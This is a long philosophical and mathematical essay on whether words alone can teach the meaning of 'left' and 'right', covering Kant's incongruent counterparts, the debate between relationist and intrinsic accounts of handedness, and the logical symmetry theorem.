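# Can left and right be explained by description alone?

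## What left and right are, and what a learner has to be told

Left and right are the two opposite sideways directions of anything that has a top and a front. Most people learn the words in early childhood, from an adult who taps the correct hand, and few could define them. Philosophers since Immanuel Kant, in the eighteenth century, have argued about whether a definition could convey their meaning, and physicists and linguists have joined the debate. To see the difficulty, suppose a speaker on the telephone tells a learner to raise her left hand. The learner speaks good English and has two hands, but she has never heard the word "left".

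The speaker might start with directions that are easier to explain. Down is the way a dropped stone falls, and up is the opposite way. Front is the way a person's toes point and the way they normally walk. Buildings and televisions have fronts too. *Can language restructure cognition?* (Majid, Bowerman and colleagues, 2004) describes how English speakers identify these by use: the front of a building is the side people enter, and the front of a television is the side they face to watch it. The speaker can explain all this without seeing the learner's room, and the learner can check down and front by dropping a pencil and taking a step.

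The speaker then tells her that left is at right angles to both up and front, but two opposite directions fit that description. She can tell up from down because stones fall down, and front from back because her eyes and toes are at the front. But each side of her body has a shoulder, an arm and a hand, with the same joints in the same order and very nearly the same lengths, so she has to guess which side is left.

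Some dictionaries define left by features of the body. Merriam-Webster's *Left* defines it for children as the side of the body where the heart mostly lies. Wordsmyth's *left* also uses the heart, and adds the example that west is on your left when you face north. Webster's Revised Unabridged Dictionary's *Left* (1913) instead uses the side on which the limbs are usually weaker, which would mislead many left-handers.

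A speaker can use the heart to teach another person left and right by telephone. The learner feels for her heartbeat and raises the correct hand, unless she is one of the rare people whose heart lies on the other side. The heart helps because their bodies are asymmetrical in the same way, and west helps because they live on the same planet. In a 1964 lecture at Cornell, recounted in Scientific American's *Galactic Challenge, Part II*, the physicist Richard Feynman removed both aids by having his students imagine that the person at the other end was a Martian at some unknown place.

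### Mirror images and handedness

A printed letter b looks like a d in a mirror standing upright beside it. The distance between any two points on the b equals the distance between the matching points on the d, and the angles match too. But sliding or turning the b on the page never makes it fit exactly over the d. Half a turn, for example, makes it a q.

Lester (2021), in *Chiral measurements*, gives the rule in coordinates. For a flat figure, reversing the sign of one coordinate, so that (x, y) becomes (x, −y), produces a mirror image. Reversing both, so that (x, y) becomes (−x, −y), may only rotate the figure by a half-turn. In a plain typeface, a half-turn changes b into q and d into p, but no movement within the page changes b or q into d or p.

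A thing is handed, or chiral, if it can't be moved or turned to match its mirror image. Hands are chiral and noses usually aren't, though Lester points out that a pimple above one nostril is enough to make a nose chiral, so the answer can depend on how closely one looks. It also depends on which movements are possible. A letter b cut out of card is chiral while it stays flat on the table, but it becomes a d if someone lifts it and turns it over. No movement in ordinary space turns a left hand into a right hand.

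Kant called pairs like the b and the d, or a person's two hands, incongruent counterparts. The two things match in every internal distance and angle but cannot fill the same space. *Space, Time and Einstein* (2002) illustrates this with a glove. A left hand has the same parts in the same arrangement as a right hand, but it will not fit into a right-hand glove.

Handedness is a property of things, whereas left and right are directions. A plain wooden chair has no handedness, because it has the same shape as its mirror image, but it still has a left side. When a learner holds up her left hand with the fingers up and the palm facing forward, the thumb points to her right. She can therefore work out the direction if she knows which hand is her left, and the hand if she knows the direction, so the speaker has to tell her only one of the two.

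### Whose left?

Even people who know the words "left" and "right" misunderstand each other about whose left is meant. Linguists analyze this using a frame of reference, the system that determines which place a phrase such as "left of the tree" refers to. Levinson (1996) distinguishes three frames of reference in *Frames of Reference and Molyneux's Question*.

A relative frame takes its directions from a viewer. "The boy is to the left of the tree" is true from where the speaker stands, but from the far side of the tree the boy is to the right of it. An intrinsic frame takes its directions from the parts of the object itself. In a scene from Levelt (1996), a ball is to the right of a chair as the viewer sees it and at the chair's own left side, and both descriptions are correct. An absolute frame uses fixed bearings such as north. Speakers of Guugu Yimithirr, an Australian language, use it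 even for parts of the body. Majid and colleagues give the example of a speaker who warns someone about an ant on their "south leg".

Shusterman and Li first divide frames of reference differently, into those that take their axes from something that can move relative to the earth, such as a person, and those tied to the environment. With a compass, the learner on the telephone could obey "raise your south hand" without knowing the word "left", but if she turned around, the same instruction would refer to her other hand.

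"Raise your left hand" belongs to the intrinsic frame, even though it concerns the learner's own body. Majid and colleagues count a phrase as relative only when it relates three things, such as a fork, a spoon and the person looking at them. "The fork is on my left" relates only two, the fork and the speaker. They also argue that the relative frame depends on the intrinsic one, because a viewer has to divide her own body into front, back, left and right before she can project those directions onto forks and spoons. If so, a learner who doesn't know which of her hands is the left one can't find out by starting with trees or spoons.

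Choosing the wrong frame is a different mistake from swapping the words "left" and "right". Someone who confuses the viewer's left with the chair's left will still be correct whenever the viewer and the chair face the same way, but someone who has swapped the words will be wrong even then. The arguments about whether words can explain left and right are about the second mistake.

### Describing and showing

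A structural description specifies how things are related without pointing to any particular thing, place or experience. "A straight stem with a round bowl joined to its lower half" is a structural description of the letter b, but it fits d equally well. The speaker's account of down was also structural, since it mentioned falling stones in general and no particular stone.

Showing, or ostension, is explaining a word by presenting or pointing to an actual example. An adult who taps a child's left hand and says "left" is showing. The child still has to work out what the word means, since "left" could just as well be the word for a hand or for being tapped. The adult may have to repeat the lesson with the child's left foot and left ear.

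A shared sample is one handed object, event or signal that speaker and learner can both examine, such as a glove on the table between them or the turning Earth. The speaker often doesn't need to point to the sample, because a description will lead the learner to it. So the dictionary entries are easy to misread, because they consist entirely of words but still depend on shared samples. "The side where the heart is" is worded like a general description, but it works for the learner because she can consult a human body, which is built the same way round as the speaker's. Similarly, "West is on your left when you face north" helps only someone who can already tell north from south, which people on Earth do with the help of particular things, such as the Pole Star or a marked compass needle.

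The dispute is about a harder case than the telephone call. In this case, the speaker may use as much structural description as he likes, but he and the listener have no shared sample to refer to.

### Grouping and labelling

Suppose the learner has a box of gloves, all of one size and pattern. The speaker might tell her three separate things about them.

He might tell her that the gloves come in two kinds, each the mirror image of the other. She may never have noticed.

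He might tell her how to group them, which means sorting handed things into two classes so that all members of a class are alike in handedness. She compares any two gloves and puts them in the same pile if she can turn and move one until it fills exactly the space the other filled. She mustn't turn any of them inside out, because that would change a glove of one kind into a glove of the other. Lester gives the general form. Two objects x and y count as similar when some permitted movement s carries y onto x, so that x = s(y), and this relation puts every object in a collection into exactly one class. If the permitted movements are rotations and shifts, the gloves fall into two classes.

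Finally, he might tell her which pile is the left-hand one. This is labelling, which means attaching the word "left" to one class and "right" to the other. The sorting test doesn't settle the labels, because she could make every comparison correctly and still not know which pile to call "left".

A little algebra makes the difference between grouping and labelling exact. Let m be a rule that gives every glove in one pile the number +1 and every glove in the other pile −1. Reflecting a glove in a mirror reverses its number, so if P(x) is the mirror image of x, then m(P(x)) = −m(x). Lester calls a measurement with this property parity-odd. Reversing all the numbers gives a new rule, −m, which is also parity-odd and groups the gloves into the same two piles. Labelling the piles means choosing between m and −m.

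That choice is a single yes-or-no answer. If the speaker can tell the learner how to label one glove, she can use the sorting to label every other glove in the pile, and her own hands by trying one on. If that first label is wrong, all the others will be wrong too, but consistent with each other.

The first two lessons leave little to argue about, since the speaker can put both into words. The dispute is mainly about labelling. Curd (1991), in *Showing and Telling*, asks whether anyone can explain the difference between right and left in words, and whether messages about physics experiments would do it. In both questions, the label is what the learner still lacks.

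### Meaning a word and recognising what it applies to

"Explaining a word" can mean two things, and much of the later disagreement depends on which one a writer means.

Before anyone has mentioned hearts, the learner can ask, "Which one is my left hand?" The question is sensible, and the speaker understands it. She is using a public word with its public meaning and relying on other people to know what it applies to. If the speaker tells her that left is the opposite of right and that people in England drive on the left, she can conclude that they don't drive on the right. She could collect hundreds of true sentences like this and draw the correct inferences from all of them, but she still couldn't raise the correct hand except by luck.

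A small child can also tell left from right without knowing the words. If he always puts each shoe on the correct foot, he can tell the two kinds of shoe apart and match them to his feet.

Now suppose the line is bad and the learner comes away with the labels swapped. The next day she hurts her right wrist and tells a doctor by telephone that she has hurt her left one. The doctor will expect the wrong wrist, but there are two accounts of what she said. On one, she said something false, because "left" is a public word and means the same when she uses it as when anyone else does. She has the meaning but has lost the ability to apply it. On the other account, she said something true in a slightly private language, and never had the public meaning at all.

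The claim that words alone cannot explain "left" can therefore mean either of two things. The first is that words alone cannot teach the learner the public meaning, so that she couldn't even use the word to ask her question. The second is that words alone cannot enable her to pick out the correct hand. A philosopher can accept the second claim and reject the first.

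## Kant on hands that match in every relation

Kant drew three different conclusions from the fact that a left hand and a right hand can match in every internal distance and angle. In 1768 he concluded that space is something more than the relations between bodies; in 1770, that people grasp the difference between the hands by intuition and not through concepts; and in 1783, that space belongs to our way of perceiving things and not to things as they are in themselves. Van Cleve and Frederick's *The Philosophy of Right and Left* collects the three texts and many of the replies. Only the 1770 conclusion is directly about what a description can convey, but most of the debate has been about the 1768 conclusion, and in that debate philosophers worked out what makes a hand a left hand.

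### Three conclusions from one pair of hands

Followers of Leibniz held that space is a system of relations among existing things and would vanish if the things did. Followers of Newton held that space exists in its own right, like a container that could be empty. Mendoza-Gurrola (2023), in *The precritical argument of incongruent counterparts and the origin of transcendental idealism*, describes Kant's earlier view as basically Leibnizian. In his 1768 essay, *On the First Ground of the Distinction of Regions in Space*, Kant sided with the Newtonians. The mathematician Leonhard Euler had already argued that the laws of motion need absolute space, but Kant wanted a proof that would convince geometers, and he thought a pair of hands supplied one.

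Two years later, Kant had given up absolute space as well. In *The Sensible and Intelligible World*, the dissertation he presented in 1770 on becoming a professor at Königsberg, he dismisses the idea of space as an infinite container as a fable. He thinks the Leibnizian view is worse, because it would make the axioms of geometry only as secure as our observations so far.

Kant's claim about hands in the dissertation depends on two technical terms, "concept" and "intuition". A concept, for Kant, is general, so any number of things can fall under it. "Glove" and "five-fingered" are concepts. An intuition is the direct awareness of one particular thing, such as the glove now in front of you. Human beings have intuitions only when something affects their senses. Kant calls some intuitions "pure", meaning that they contain no sensation and present only the form that all our sensations take. He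 thinks our awareness of space is a pure intuition. When people speak of different spaces, he says, they mean parts of a single boundless space, whereas different gloves are separate things that fall under the same concept.

Kant says that no general concepts can capture what distinguishes a left hand from a perfectly matching right hand. We can see the difference only by pure intuition. His second example is a pair of triangles on opposite hemispheres of a globe, with corresponding sides and angles equal. If the three sides differ in length and the triangles are mirror images, sliding one across the globe will never make it cover the other. Lifting it off and turning it over doesn't help either, because then it bulges the wrong way. Van Cleve (1991) says in *Introduction to the Arguments of 1770 and 1783* that Kant now uses the hands to illustrate a point about how we represent space, and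 no longer to show that space is an absolute being.

Kant returned to the hands in the *Prolegomena to Any Future Metaphysics* (1783), where he asks what could be more like his hand than its image in a mirror. He argues that we can find no internal difference between the two by thought alone, yet we learn through the senses that they differ, because the glove of one will not go on the other. Kant's solution is that hands, as we know them, are appearances rather than things as they are in themselves, and that space is the form in which things appear to us.

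This conclusion needs the extra premise that if hands were things in themselves, pure thought could discover every internal difference between them. A reader who sees no reason to think pure thought could do this can accept everything Kant says about gloves without accepting the conclusion. *Handedness, Idealism, and Freedom* traces support for this premise to Kant's theory of freedom, a distant part of his philosophy. The hands do not appear in the *Critique of Pure Reason*, even though, as Walsh points out in *Incongruent Counterparts and Causality*, Kant argues there for the same view of space as a pure intuition.

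### The hand alone in the universe

For the 1768 argument, Kant asks the reader to imagine that the first thing ever created was a single human hand. With the unstated steps filled in, the argument runs:

1. A hand alone in the universe would already be either a left hand or a right hand.
2. Which of the two it was would be a spatial fact.
3. The distances and angles within the hand do not settle which it is, because they are the same in both kinds of hand.
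4. Relations to other bodies do not settle it, because there are no other bodies.
5. If space were nothing but relations between bodies and their parts, every spatial fact about the hand would consist in relations within the hand or relations to other bodies.
6. So space is more than relations between bodies.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a relationist (someone who holds Leibniz's view of space) must dispute one of them. A short proof establishes the claim about distances and angles, so the relationist should dispute the premise that the lone hand must already be left or right.

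Kant defends that premise by arguing that if the hand were neither left nor right, it "would fit equally well on either side of the human body", which he says is impossible. Remnant (1991), in *Incongruent Counterparts and Absolute Space*, a paper he first read in 1961, finds an inconsistency here. Kant counts it against his opponent that she can't say whether an isolated hand is left or right, yet he assumes that one could say of an isolated body without hands which side was left and which was right. If nothing about a solitary hand makes it a left hand, then nothing about a solitary torso makes one of its shoulders the left shoulder.

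Severo (2005), in *Three Remarks on the Interpretation of Kant on Incongruent Counterparts*, thinks this is unfair to Kant, because the thought experiment requires only that a hand have a definite form, so that it will fit one wrist and not the other. No one has to name the sides of the body. That seems right, but the argument still fails. Severo locates the mistake in the step from the thought experiment to the conclusion that Leibniz was wrong.

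Huggett (2024), in *Through the Looking Glass and What Immanuel Found There*, explains why a relationist can accept that the hand fits only one wrist. Suppose the arriving body is perfectly symmetrical and has both its hands. However the body arrives, the lone hand will match one of its hands and not the other. Kant believes there are two possible outcomes, a match with the left hand and a match with the right. This assumes there is already a fact about which of the body's hands is the left one. The relationist denies this, so for her there is only one possible outcome, in which the lone hand matches one of the body's hands and not the other.

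The case is harder if the body has marks on it. Huggett imagines a duplicate of his own body, with a wedding ring on one hand and a healing graze on the other. There are now two distinct outcomes, because the lone hand might match the ringed hand or the grazed one, and the description of the lone hand doesn't settle which. The hand need not have had a hidden feature that settled this in advance, because matching in handedness can be a relation that begins when the second body arrives, as distance is. Huggett points out that the description doesn't settle how far from the hand the body will land either, and nobody concludes that the hand has a hidden property of "far apartness".

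The comparison with distance is imperfect because a hand can move closer to a body or farther away, but in ordinary space it can't move from matching the ringed hand to matching the grazed one. The relationist therefore has to explain which movements are possible and why. Huggett acknowledges this need, which becomes more pressing when we consider other kinds of space.

Absolute space wouldn't obviously help Kant even if the relationist failed. He says that being left and being right are different relations to space, but he never says what those relations are. Huggett tries to supply one by imagining that space has a built-in orientation, as though there were a tiny standard hand at every point. A lone hand could then agree or disagree with the standard. But the body with the ring could still arrive in either of two ways, unless one adds that a left hand must agree with the standard in every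 space, and it is hard to see what would make that true. Rukgaber (2016), in *The Asymmetry of Space*, argues that Kant believed space has a directional asymmetry of its own, and that Kant's argument succeeds on that understanding. That may be right, but the argument then depends largely on a belief about space that Kant assumed rather than derived from the example of the hands.

### Turning a hand over

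August Ferdinand Möbius pointed out in 1827 that a solid object could become its mirror image if there were a fourth dimension to turn it in, just as the card letter b does when it is lifted off the table and turned over. If the fourth direction is at right angles to the usual three, each point of a left-hand glove has coordinates (x, y, z, 0), with a zero because the glove has no thickness in the new direction. Rotating the glove through an angle θ in the plane of the first and fourth directions moves each point to (x cos θ, y, z, x sin θ), without stretching or bending the glove. After half a turn, cos θ is −1 and sin θ is 0, so each point is at (−x, y, z, 0). The glove is back in ordinary space and now fits the right hand.

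In a four-dimensional universe, then, a lone hand would be neither left nor right. So a hand's shape is not enough to make it left or right, because the number of dimensions matters too. This doesn't show that Kant was wrong about the space we live in. As Severo notes, Kant had written in 1747 that spaces with more dimensions, if they were possible, would not belong to our world, and even Möbius didn't think that such a turn could physically happen.

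The same thing can happen without an extra dimension. A long strip of paper given a half twist and glued end to end forms a Möbius strip, which has only one side. Suppose the ink of a letter b soaks right through the paper, so that the letter belongs to the strip and not to one face of it. If the letter slides once around the loop, it comes back as the mirror image of any b that stayed behind. Geometers call such a surface non-orientable, meaning that one could not place a small hand at every point without a sudden switch somewhere from one handedness to the other.

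A three-dimensional space could have the same kind of twist. In *The shapes of incongruent counterparts*, Parsons (2007) sends the comic-strip astronaut Buck Rogers on a long flight through such a space. When Rogers returns, everything on Earth looks to him like its mirror image, while the people who stayed behind would say that he had changed. His left glove now fits their right hands, although nobody has stretched it or turned it inside out. In that universe no hand has an incongruent counterpart, and a lone hand again needn't be left or right.

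These examples damage Kant's argument, but some philosophers think they support his conclusion. *Incongruent counterparts and the reality of space* (2009) starts from the point that the two hands have the same intrinsic properties, and explains handedness by the orientable structure of space. Whether a hand could be made to match its mirror image depends on the shape of the whole space, including regions that contain no bodies, and it is not obvious how relations between bodies could determine that shape. Huggett concedes that, in his view, nobody has yet fully answered this challenge. He proposes that an abstract mathematical space determines which movements are possible, and grants that the relationist has to justify using it.

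So Kant may have been right in 1768 that space is more than relations between bodies. But the newer argument is about whether a hand is handed at all. It gives no reason to think that a hand alone in an orientable universe is already a left hand.

### What makes a hand a left hand

Besides Kant's account of what makes a hand left, there are two main ones. On the first, leftness is intrinsic, so a hand has it regardless of what else exists. On the second, a hand is left because of how it compares with other handed things.

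Huggett defends the comparative account, which he calls the fitting account. He starts with a universe containing only hands of one size and shape. He sorts them as the learner sorted her gloves, putting two hands in the same class if they can be superposed. There is a fact about which hands belong with any given hand, but which class is called "left" is a convention. Pooley (2001), in *Handedness, parity violation, and the reality of space*, also defends a relational account against Kant.

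The account then has to cover things of different kinds. A large hand and a small one have the same handedness if they could be superposed after a change of scale. A fist has the same handedness as an open hand if normal finger movements turn one into the other. A glove has the same handedness as a hand if the inside of the glove fits the outside of the hand without stretching badly. A screw has the same handedness as a hand if turning it the way the curled fingertips point makes it advance in the direction of the thumb.

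People could easily have agreed on the opposite rule for screws, turning them from fingertips to knuckles, and then every screw we call right-handed would be called left-handed. Huggett adds that if the world contained many irregular rocks, all of one shape or its mirror image, the choice of which rocks to class with right hands might be completely arbitrary. So even grouping involves some convention once it goes beyond things of the same shape. But a speaker can put the convention into words. Fingertips, knuckles and thumbs are easy to tell apart by description, and a learner who heard the rule could match her screws to her hands correctly without knowing which hand was the left.

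Contrary to what Huggett says, an object in Euclidean space can sometimes be moved to match its mirror image even if no plane divides it into mirror-image halves. Severo describes an example, which Martin Gardner illustrated. If a rectangular sheet of paper has one corner folded up and the diagonally opposite corner folded down, each through a right angle, it matches its mirror image but has no such plane. The fitting account still holds, because it sorts objects by whether they can be superposed and doesn't rely on finding a plane.

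The main objection to the fitting account is that handedness seems to belong to the hand itself more than the account allows. Most people would say that their two hands differ in shape, and that a thing's shape is part of how it is in itself. Parsons defends this common-sense view. He treats being left-hand-shaped and being right-hand-shaped as specific versions of the general property of being hand-shaped, much as scarlet and crimson are versions of red.

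A one-sided space is a problem for this view too. In such a twisted universe, a left hand can travel along a path that brings it into the same position and shape as a right hand. Merely moving an object doesn't alter its intrinsic properties, so the two hands there must be intrinsically alike. But the twist may be billions of miles away, so a left hand there seems to have exactly the shape of a left hand here, and likewise for right hands. If all of that is true, left and right hands are intrinsically alike here as well.

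Parsons answers that hands in the twisted universe have a third shape. They are hand-shaped without being left-hand-shaped or right-hand-shaped, and he calls them non-orientably hand-shaped. So they do not have the same shape as the hands in our universe, and the chain of comparisons fails.

Parsons acknowledges that his view has awkward consequences. If hands of the third shape can exist alongside ordinary ones, two gloves on a table might look identical and fit the same hand today, although only one of them could come back from a long enough trip fitting the other hand. If the two sorts can't exist together, the shape of one glove restricts the shapes that all other gloves can have, which is strange if shape is intrinsic. Parsons also considers what would happen if God put a twist in space far from Earth. On Parsons's view, every glove on Earth would change shape at that instant. He accepts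 this, and says that it would be a widespread miracle, not an influence travelling from the twist to the gloves.

Parsons shows that the intrinsic view is consistent. Still, it is hard to believe that a glove has a shape that measuring it could never reveal, and that only a trip around the universe could. The fitting account doesn't need such a shape. But the choice between the two accounts makes little difference to the learner on the telephone. If leftness is an intrinsic property, so is its mirror image, rightness, and she still has to find out which of the two the word "left" means.

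### Can mathematics tell the hands apart?

Critics have also attacked the 1770 claim that concepts alone can't capture the difference. Severo reports that they consider it mathematically false, because mathematicians can distinguish incongruent counterparts without intuition. The authors he lists include Gauss, Felix Klein and Hermann Weyl.

A simple calculation shows how this is possible. Imagine three arrows from the middle of a flat hand, the first pointing toward the fingertips, the second toward the thumb's side and the third straight out of the palm. In some system of coordinates, they might be (0, 0, 1), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Taken in that order, their determinant, a standard formula that turns these nine numbers into one, is +1. For the mirror-image hand, whose thumb arrow is (−1, 0, 0), it is −1. Turning either hand leaves its determinant unchanged. Given coordinates for a thousand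 hands, someone who had never seen a hand could therefore sort them all into the two kinds by arithmetic.

The calculation is a good answer to Kant's actual claim, which was that only pure intuition reveals the hands' incongruity, meaning that they can't fill the same space. It establishes this without anyone looking at anything. But it only sorts hands into two groups. To label the groups, the learner has to know whether +1 goes with "left", and this depends on how the axes lie in the room. If x runs east, y north and z up, the hand that scored +1 is a left hand, but if x runs west instead, the same hand scores −1.

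Giulini (2026) explains in *The Meaning and Facets of Symmetry in Physics* that the transformations preserving every distance in space include reflections as well as rotations and shifts. To exclude the reflections, space must be given an orientation in addition to its distances. There are two possible orientations, each the mirror image of the other.

Severo compares the case with colour. Describing red and blue light by wavelength distinguishes them but doesn't convey what red looks like. Description helps less with labelling hands than with labelling colours. Red light has the longer wavelength, so a learner who had never seen red could still find the red lamp with the right instrument and label it, but she couldn't use the geometry of hands to work out which one to label "left".

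A narrower version of the 1770 claim therefore survives. A geometrical description in general terms can tell a learner that there are two kinds of hand and how to sort them, but not which kind is called "left". This doesn't depend on absolute space or on the lone hand. The fitting account, which defeats the 1768 argument, also explains why. If the names are a convention, the learner has to know which convention the speaker's community adopted, and people fixed that convention by reference to particular hands. Bennett later attributed a thesis of this kind, about explaining the words, to Kant. This thesis doesn't support Kant's further claim that what the learner lacks is a pure intuition, since sending the learner one labelled glove would be enough.

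## Why a relational description fits both mirror images

A proof shows that a geometrical description cannot determine which kind of hand the word "left" refers to. The same argument applies to any collection of things and any set of relations between them, and logicians routinely use it to show that something can't be defined.

### The symmetry theorem

Suppose Ann, Beth and Carol are sitting on a bench with Beth in the middle, and the only relation a speaker may mention is sitting next to someone. He can pick out Beth as the person who sits next to two people. He can't pick out Ann, because whatever he says about her is also true of Carol. Each sits next to exactly one person, who has one other neighbour.

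A symmetry, or automorphism, is a rearrangement that preserves every relation the description mentions. It sends each member of the collection to itself or another member, and exactly one member is sent to each. A relation holds between some members exactly when it holds between the members they are sent to. Exchanging Ann and Carol is a symmetry of the bench. Exchanging Ann and Beth isn't, because Beth sits next to Carol and Ann doesn't.

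If a symmetry carries a to b, every formula true of a is true of b. *Definability and automorphisms* (2014), a lecture handout from UCLA, derives this theorem from a more general one about any two structures that match relation for relation. A formula is a sentence with a gap in it, such as "__ sits next to exactly one person". Every formula, however long, is built from basic statements about the relations using "not", "and", "or", "there is" and "every". The proof covers the basic statements and then each of these ways of combining them.

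1. A basic statement such as "x sits next to y" has the same truth value before and after the rearrangement, by the definition of a symmetry.
2. If two formulas keep their truth values, so does anything made from them with "not", "and" or "or", because its truth depends only on theirs.
3. Suppose "there is someone who stands in such-and-such a relation to x" is true of a, and c is such a person. The symmetry sends c to some d, and by the earlier steps d stands in that relation to b. So the formula is true of b too. The argument also works backwards, because whoever stands in the relation to b is the person some member was sent to.
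4. "Every" needs no separate argument, since "everyone does" means "there is no one who doesn't".

The same proof works for formulas with several gaps, which describe several things at once. Letting the speaker talk about sets of things doesn't help him either, because a symmetry carries sets to sets. A proper name would help, because if he can say "Ann", exchanging Ann and Carol no longer preserves everything he can say. But then the learner has to know which woman is Ann.

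The UCLA handout applies the theorem to numbers. In a language with names only for 0, 1 and multiplication, cubing every real number is a symmetry, because the cube of a product is the product of the cubes. Cubing takes the cube root of 2 to 2. So no formula in that language picks out the whole numbers, because it would have to be true of 2 and false of its cube root, which the theorem rules out.

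### Four points and six distances

For points in space, the relations are distances. Reflecting space in a horizontal plane sends the point (x, y, z) to (x, y, −z). The distance between two points is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. The reflection reverses the sign of the difference in z, but squaring removes the sign, so every distance stays the same and the reflection is a symmetry. A symmetry is only a way of pairing points with points, so it doesn't matter that nobody can physically reflect a hand. Including angles in the description would add no information, since the distances determine them.

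Take the points O (0, 0, 0), A (1, 0, 0), B (0, 2, 0) and C (0, 0, 3). Reflecting C in the plane through O, A and B gives C′ (0, 0, −3).

| Quantity | With C | With C′ |
|---|---|---|
| O to A | 1 | 1 |
| O to B | 2 | 2 |
| O to C or C′ | 3 | 3 |
| A to B | √5 | √5 |
| A to C or C′ | √10 | √10 |
| B to C or C′ | √13 | √13 |
| Volume of the solid with these corners | 1 | 1 |
| Determinant | +6 | −6 |

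The determinant is the formula that turned the three arrows of a hand into a single number. Here the arrows run from O to the other three points and lie along the axes, so the determinant is 1 × 2 × 3 in one case and 1 × 2 × (−3) in the other. The volume is a sixth of the determinant with its sign dropped.

The six distances determine everything about the determinant except its sign. The dot product of the arrows to A and B is (OA² + OB² − AB²)/2, which is zero when the arrows are at right angles. Here it is (1 + 4 − 5)/2 = 0, and the other two pairs also give 0. A three-by-three grid with the squared lengths 1, 4 and 9 on the diagonal and the dot products everywhere else has a determinant of 36. The determinant of this grid always equals the square of the arrows' determinant, so the arrows' determinant is either +6 or −6. Any calculation that uses only numbers the two figures share gives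 the same result for both, so the distances can't determine which sign is right.

Lester calls measurements such as distance and volume parity-even, because they give the same result for a thing and its mirror image. Dropping the sign of a parity-odd measurement, such as the determinant, makes it parity-even, but also removes the part that distinguishes the thing from its mirror image.

The learner on the telephone could build the figure from six rods. The speaker tells her to cut them to 10, 20, 30, 22.4, 31.6 and 36.1 centimetres, and tells her which ends to join. She lays the triangle OAB on the table and joins the other three rods above it. If she had turned the triangle over first, she would have built the mirror image, with every rod still the correct length. The speaker could prevent this by telling her whether O, A and B should run clockwise as she looks down, but she would need to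 have seen a clock to understand the instruction. As Huggett says, someone asked to build a hand from a list of all the relations between its parts could build a left or a right one.

It takes at least four points to tell a handed object from its mirror image, because any three points lie in a plane, and reflection in that plane leaves them where they are. Huggett notes that every handed object in three dimensions has four points on its surface that can't be made to coincide with the corresponding four on its mirror image. On a hand, these could be ink spots on the wrist, the middle fingertip, the tip of the thumb and the back of the hand.

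### Why sending coordinates does not help

The coordinates of C and C′ are different, so it might seem that the speaker should send coordinates instead of distances. The learner would have no trouble with the plus and minus signs. The UCLA handout defines "less than" using only addition and multiplication: x is less than y if adding the square of some non-zero number to x gives y. The positive numbers are therefore the squares of the non-zero ones, and she can work this out without looking at anything. (The two square roots of −1 are harder to tell apart.)

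But she also has to turn the numbers into places in her room. She might choose a corner of the table as O and run the first two axes along the edges that meet there. The third axis is at right angles to both, and the speaker can tell her to point it up from the table. She still has to decide which edge is the first axis and which is the second, and exchanging them turns the figure into its mirror image. Whichever she chooses, she and the speaker will both calculate a determinant of +6 because they are using the same list of numbers, even if the figure on her table is the mirror image of the one on his.

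Van Fraassen (1997), in *Putnam's Paradox*, describes a similar difficulty with a perfectly symmetrical sphere. Mathematically, there are many ways to assign coordinates to its surface, but nobody can choose one by description because no point differs from any other. We can choose one for the Earth because we can identify a spot independently and call it the North Pole. The learner likewise needs some way other than the numbers to identify one of the two directions in her room.

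Engineers usually avoid the problem by agreeing to use right-handed axes, and they explain these with the thumb and fingers of a right hand.

### Counting the missing choices

If a description fits the learner's surroundings, it can be matched to them in exactly as many ways as the surroundings have symmetries. A matching assigns each item in the description to something in her surroundings so that all the stated relations hold. Applying any symmetry of the surroundings to a matching also gives a matching. Every other matching can be reached this way, because going from the things back to the description by one matching, then forward to the things by another, preserves every relation and is therefore a symmetry.

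Weinstein's *Lecture 03.23* (2016) counts the symmetries of every network of four points. One network is like four people around a square table, where the only relation is sitting next to someone. It has eight symmetries, because the first person can take any of the four seats and the rest can follow in either direction. If the speaker numbers the diners 1 to 4 in order around the table, the learner has eight correct ways to assign the numbers.

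Space has infinitely many symmetries, since one can shift or rotate it by any amount. These shifts and rotations don't matter to the learner, because a shifted or rotated copy of the speaker's figure of rods is still correct. Her matchings fall into two families. Shifts and rotations can turn any matching into any other in the same family, but getting from one family to the other takes a reflection. A second reflection restores the handedness that the first one reversed, so there is no third family and the learner has only one yes-or-no choice to make.

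If the description is complete, she has only one choice to make, however large the scene is. Suppose the speaker describes a thousand gloves lying on a floor. If he gives only the distances within each glove, she has to choose for each glove separately, so there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. If he also gives the distances between points on different gloves, her choice for one glove settles all the others, which leaves only two versions of the whole scene, each the mirror image of the other.

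### A lopsided world

Reflection preserves distances, but some things in the world are more common on one side than the other. "Right is the side most people write with" is a structural description because it names no particular person or place, yet it is true of only one side. The proof doesn't apply here because it requires reflection to preserve everything the speaker can mention. He can now mention writing, and reflecting the human population would make most people write with their left hand.

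Logicians call a structure rigid if its only symmetry is the one that leaves everything where it is. Weinstein states a theorem that in a finite network, a formula can define any set of members that every symmetry preserves. So every member of a rigid finite network has a description true of it alone. If the world is asymmetric enough, the symmetry theorem can't show that "left" is indefinable.

But the learner could have this description and still not know which hand to raise. Suppose she is in a closed room with plain furniture, has never seen anyone write, and uses both hands equally well. The speaker tells her that most people write with the right hand, and she believes him. To use this fact, she has to see some of these people, or an object that someone has matched to them, such as scissors made for the majority.

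The more general theorem, about two structures that match, explains why. In a second possible world, her room is the same but everything outside it is replaced by its mirror image. Unless the laws of nature distinguish mirror images, the speaker could send the same words in both worlds, and they would be true in both. Yet the hand most people write with would match one of her hands in the first world and the other in the second. She lacks a relation between the things in her room and the things outside it.

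It wouldn't be enough for the learner's own body to be lopsided. Huggett imagines a body whose hands are exact mirror images in shape, but one is heavier. If the learner's hands were like that, she could tell them apart by weighing them. But the speaker couldn't define left for her as the side of the heavier hand unless he knew that her heavier hand was the left one. For that, either somebody must have compared her hands with his, or he must have reason to think that everyone's hands are heavier on the same side, as he has reason to think that everyone's heart is on the same side.

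The learner is still better off than someone in a separate universe. Huggett points out that, on the fitting account, a hand in one universe is neither the same as nor opposite to a hand in another, because nothing in one is spatially related to anything in the other. The learner and the speaker live in the same space, so if that space is orientable, there is a fact about which of her hands matches his left, and she only needs a way to find it out.

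### When the relations are open too

Philosophers have raised a broader objection to structural descriptions. In the 1920s, Bertrand Russell argued that we know only the structure of the external world. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that this would be almost no knowledge. *Is Structure Not Enough* quotes the theorem behind his reply: for any given structure, the members of any collection of the right size stand in some system of relations that has that structure.

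If someone says that some relation arranges four teacups in a line, he is right as long as there are four cups, because you can list their names in any order and "comes just before on the list" is such a relation. But if he says that the cups are standing in a straight line on the table, ten centimetres apart, he could easily be wrong, because he has said which relation he means and anyone with a ruler can check. The learner's case is like the second one, because she knows what distance is and the six distances rule out nearly every arrangement of four points.

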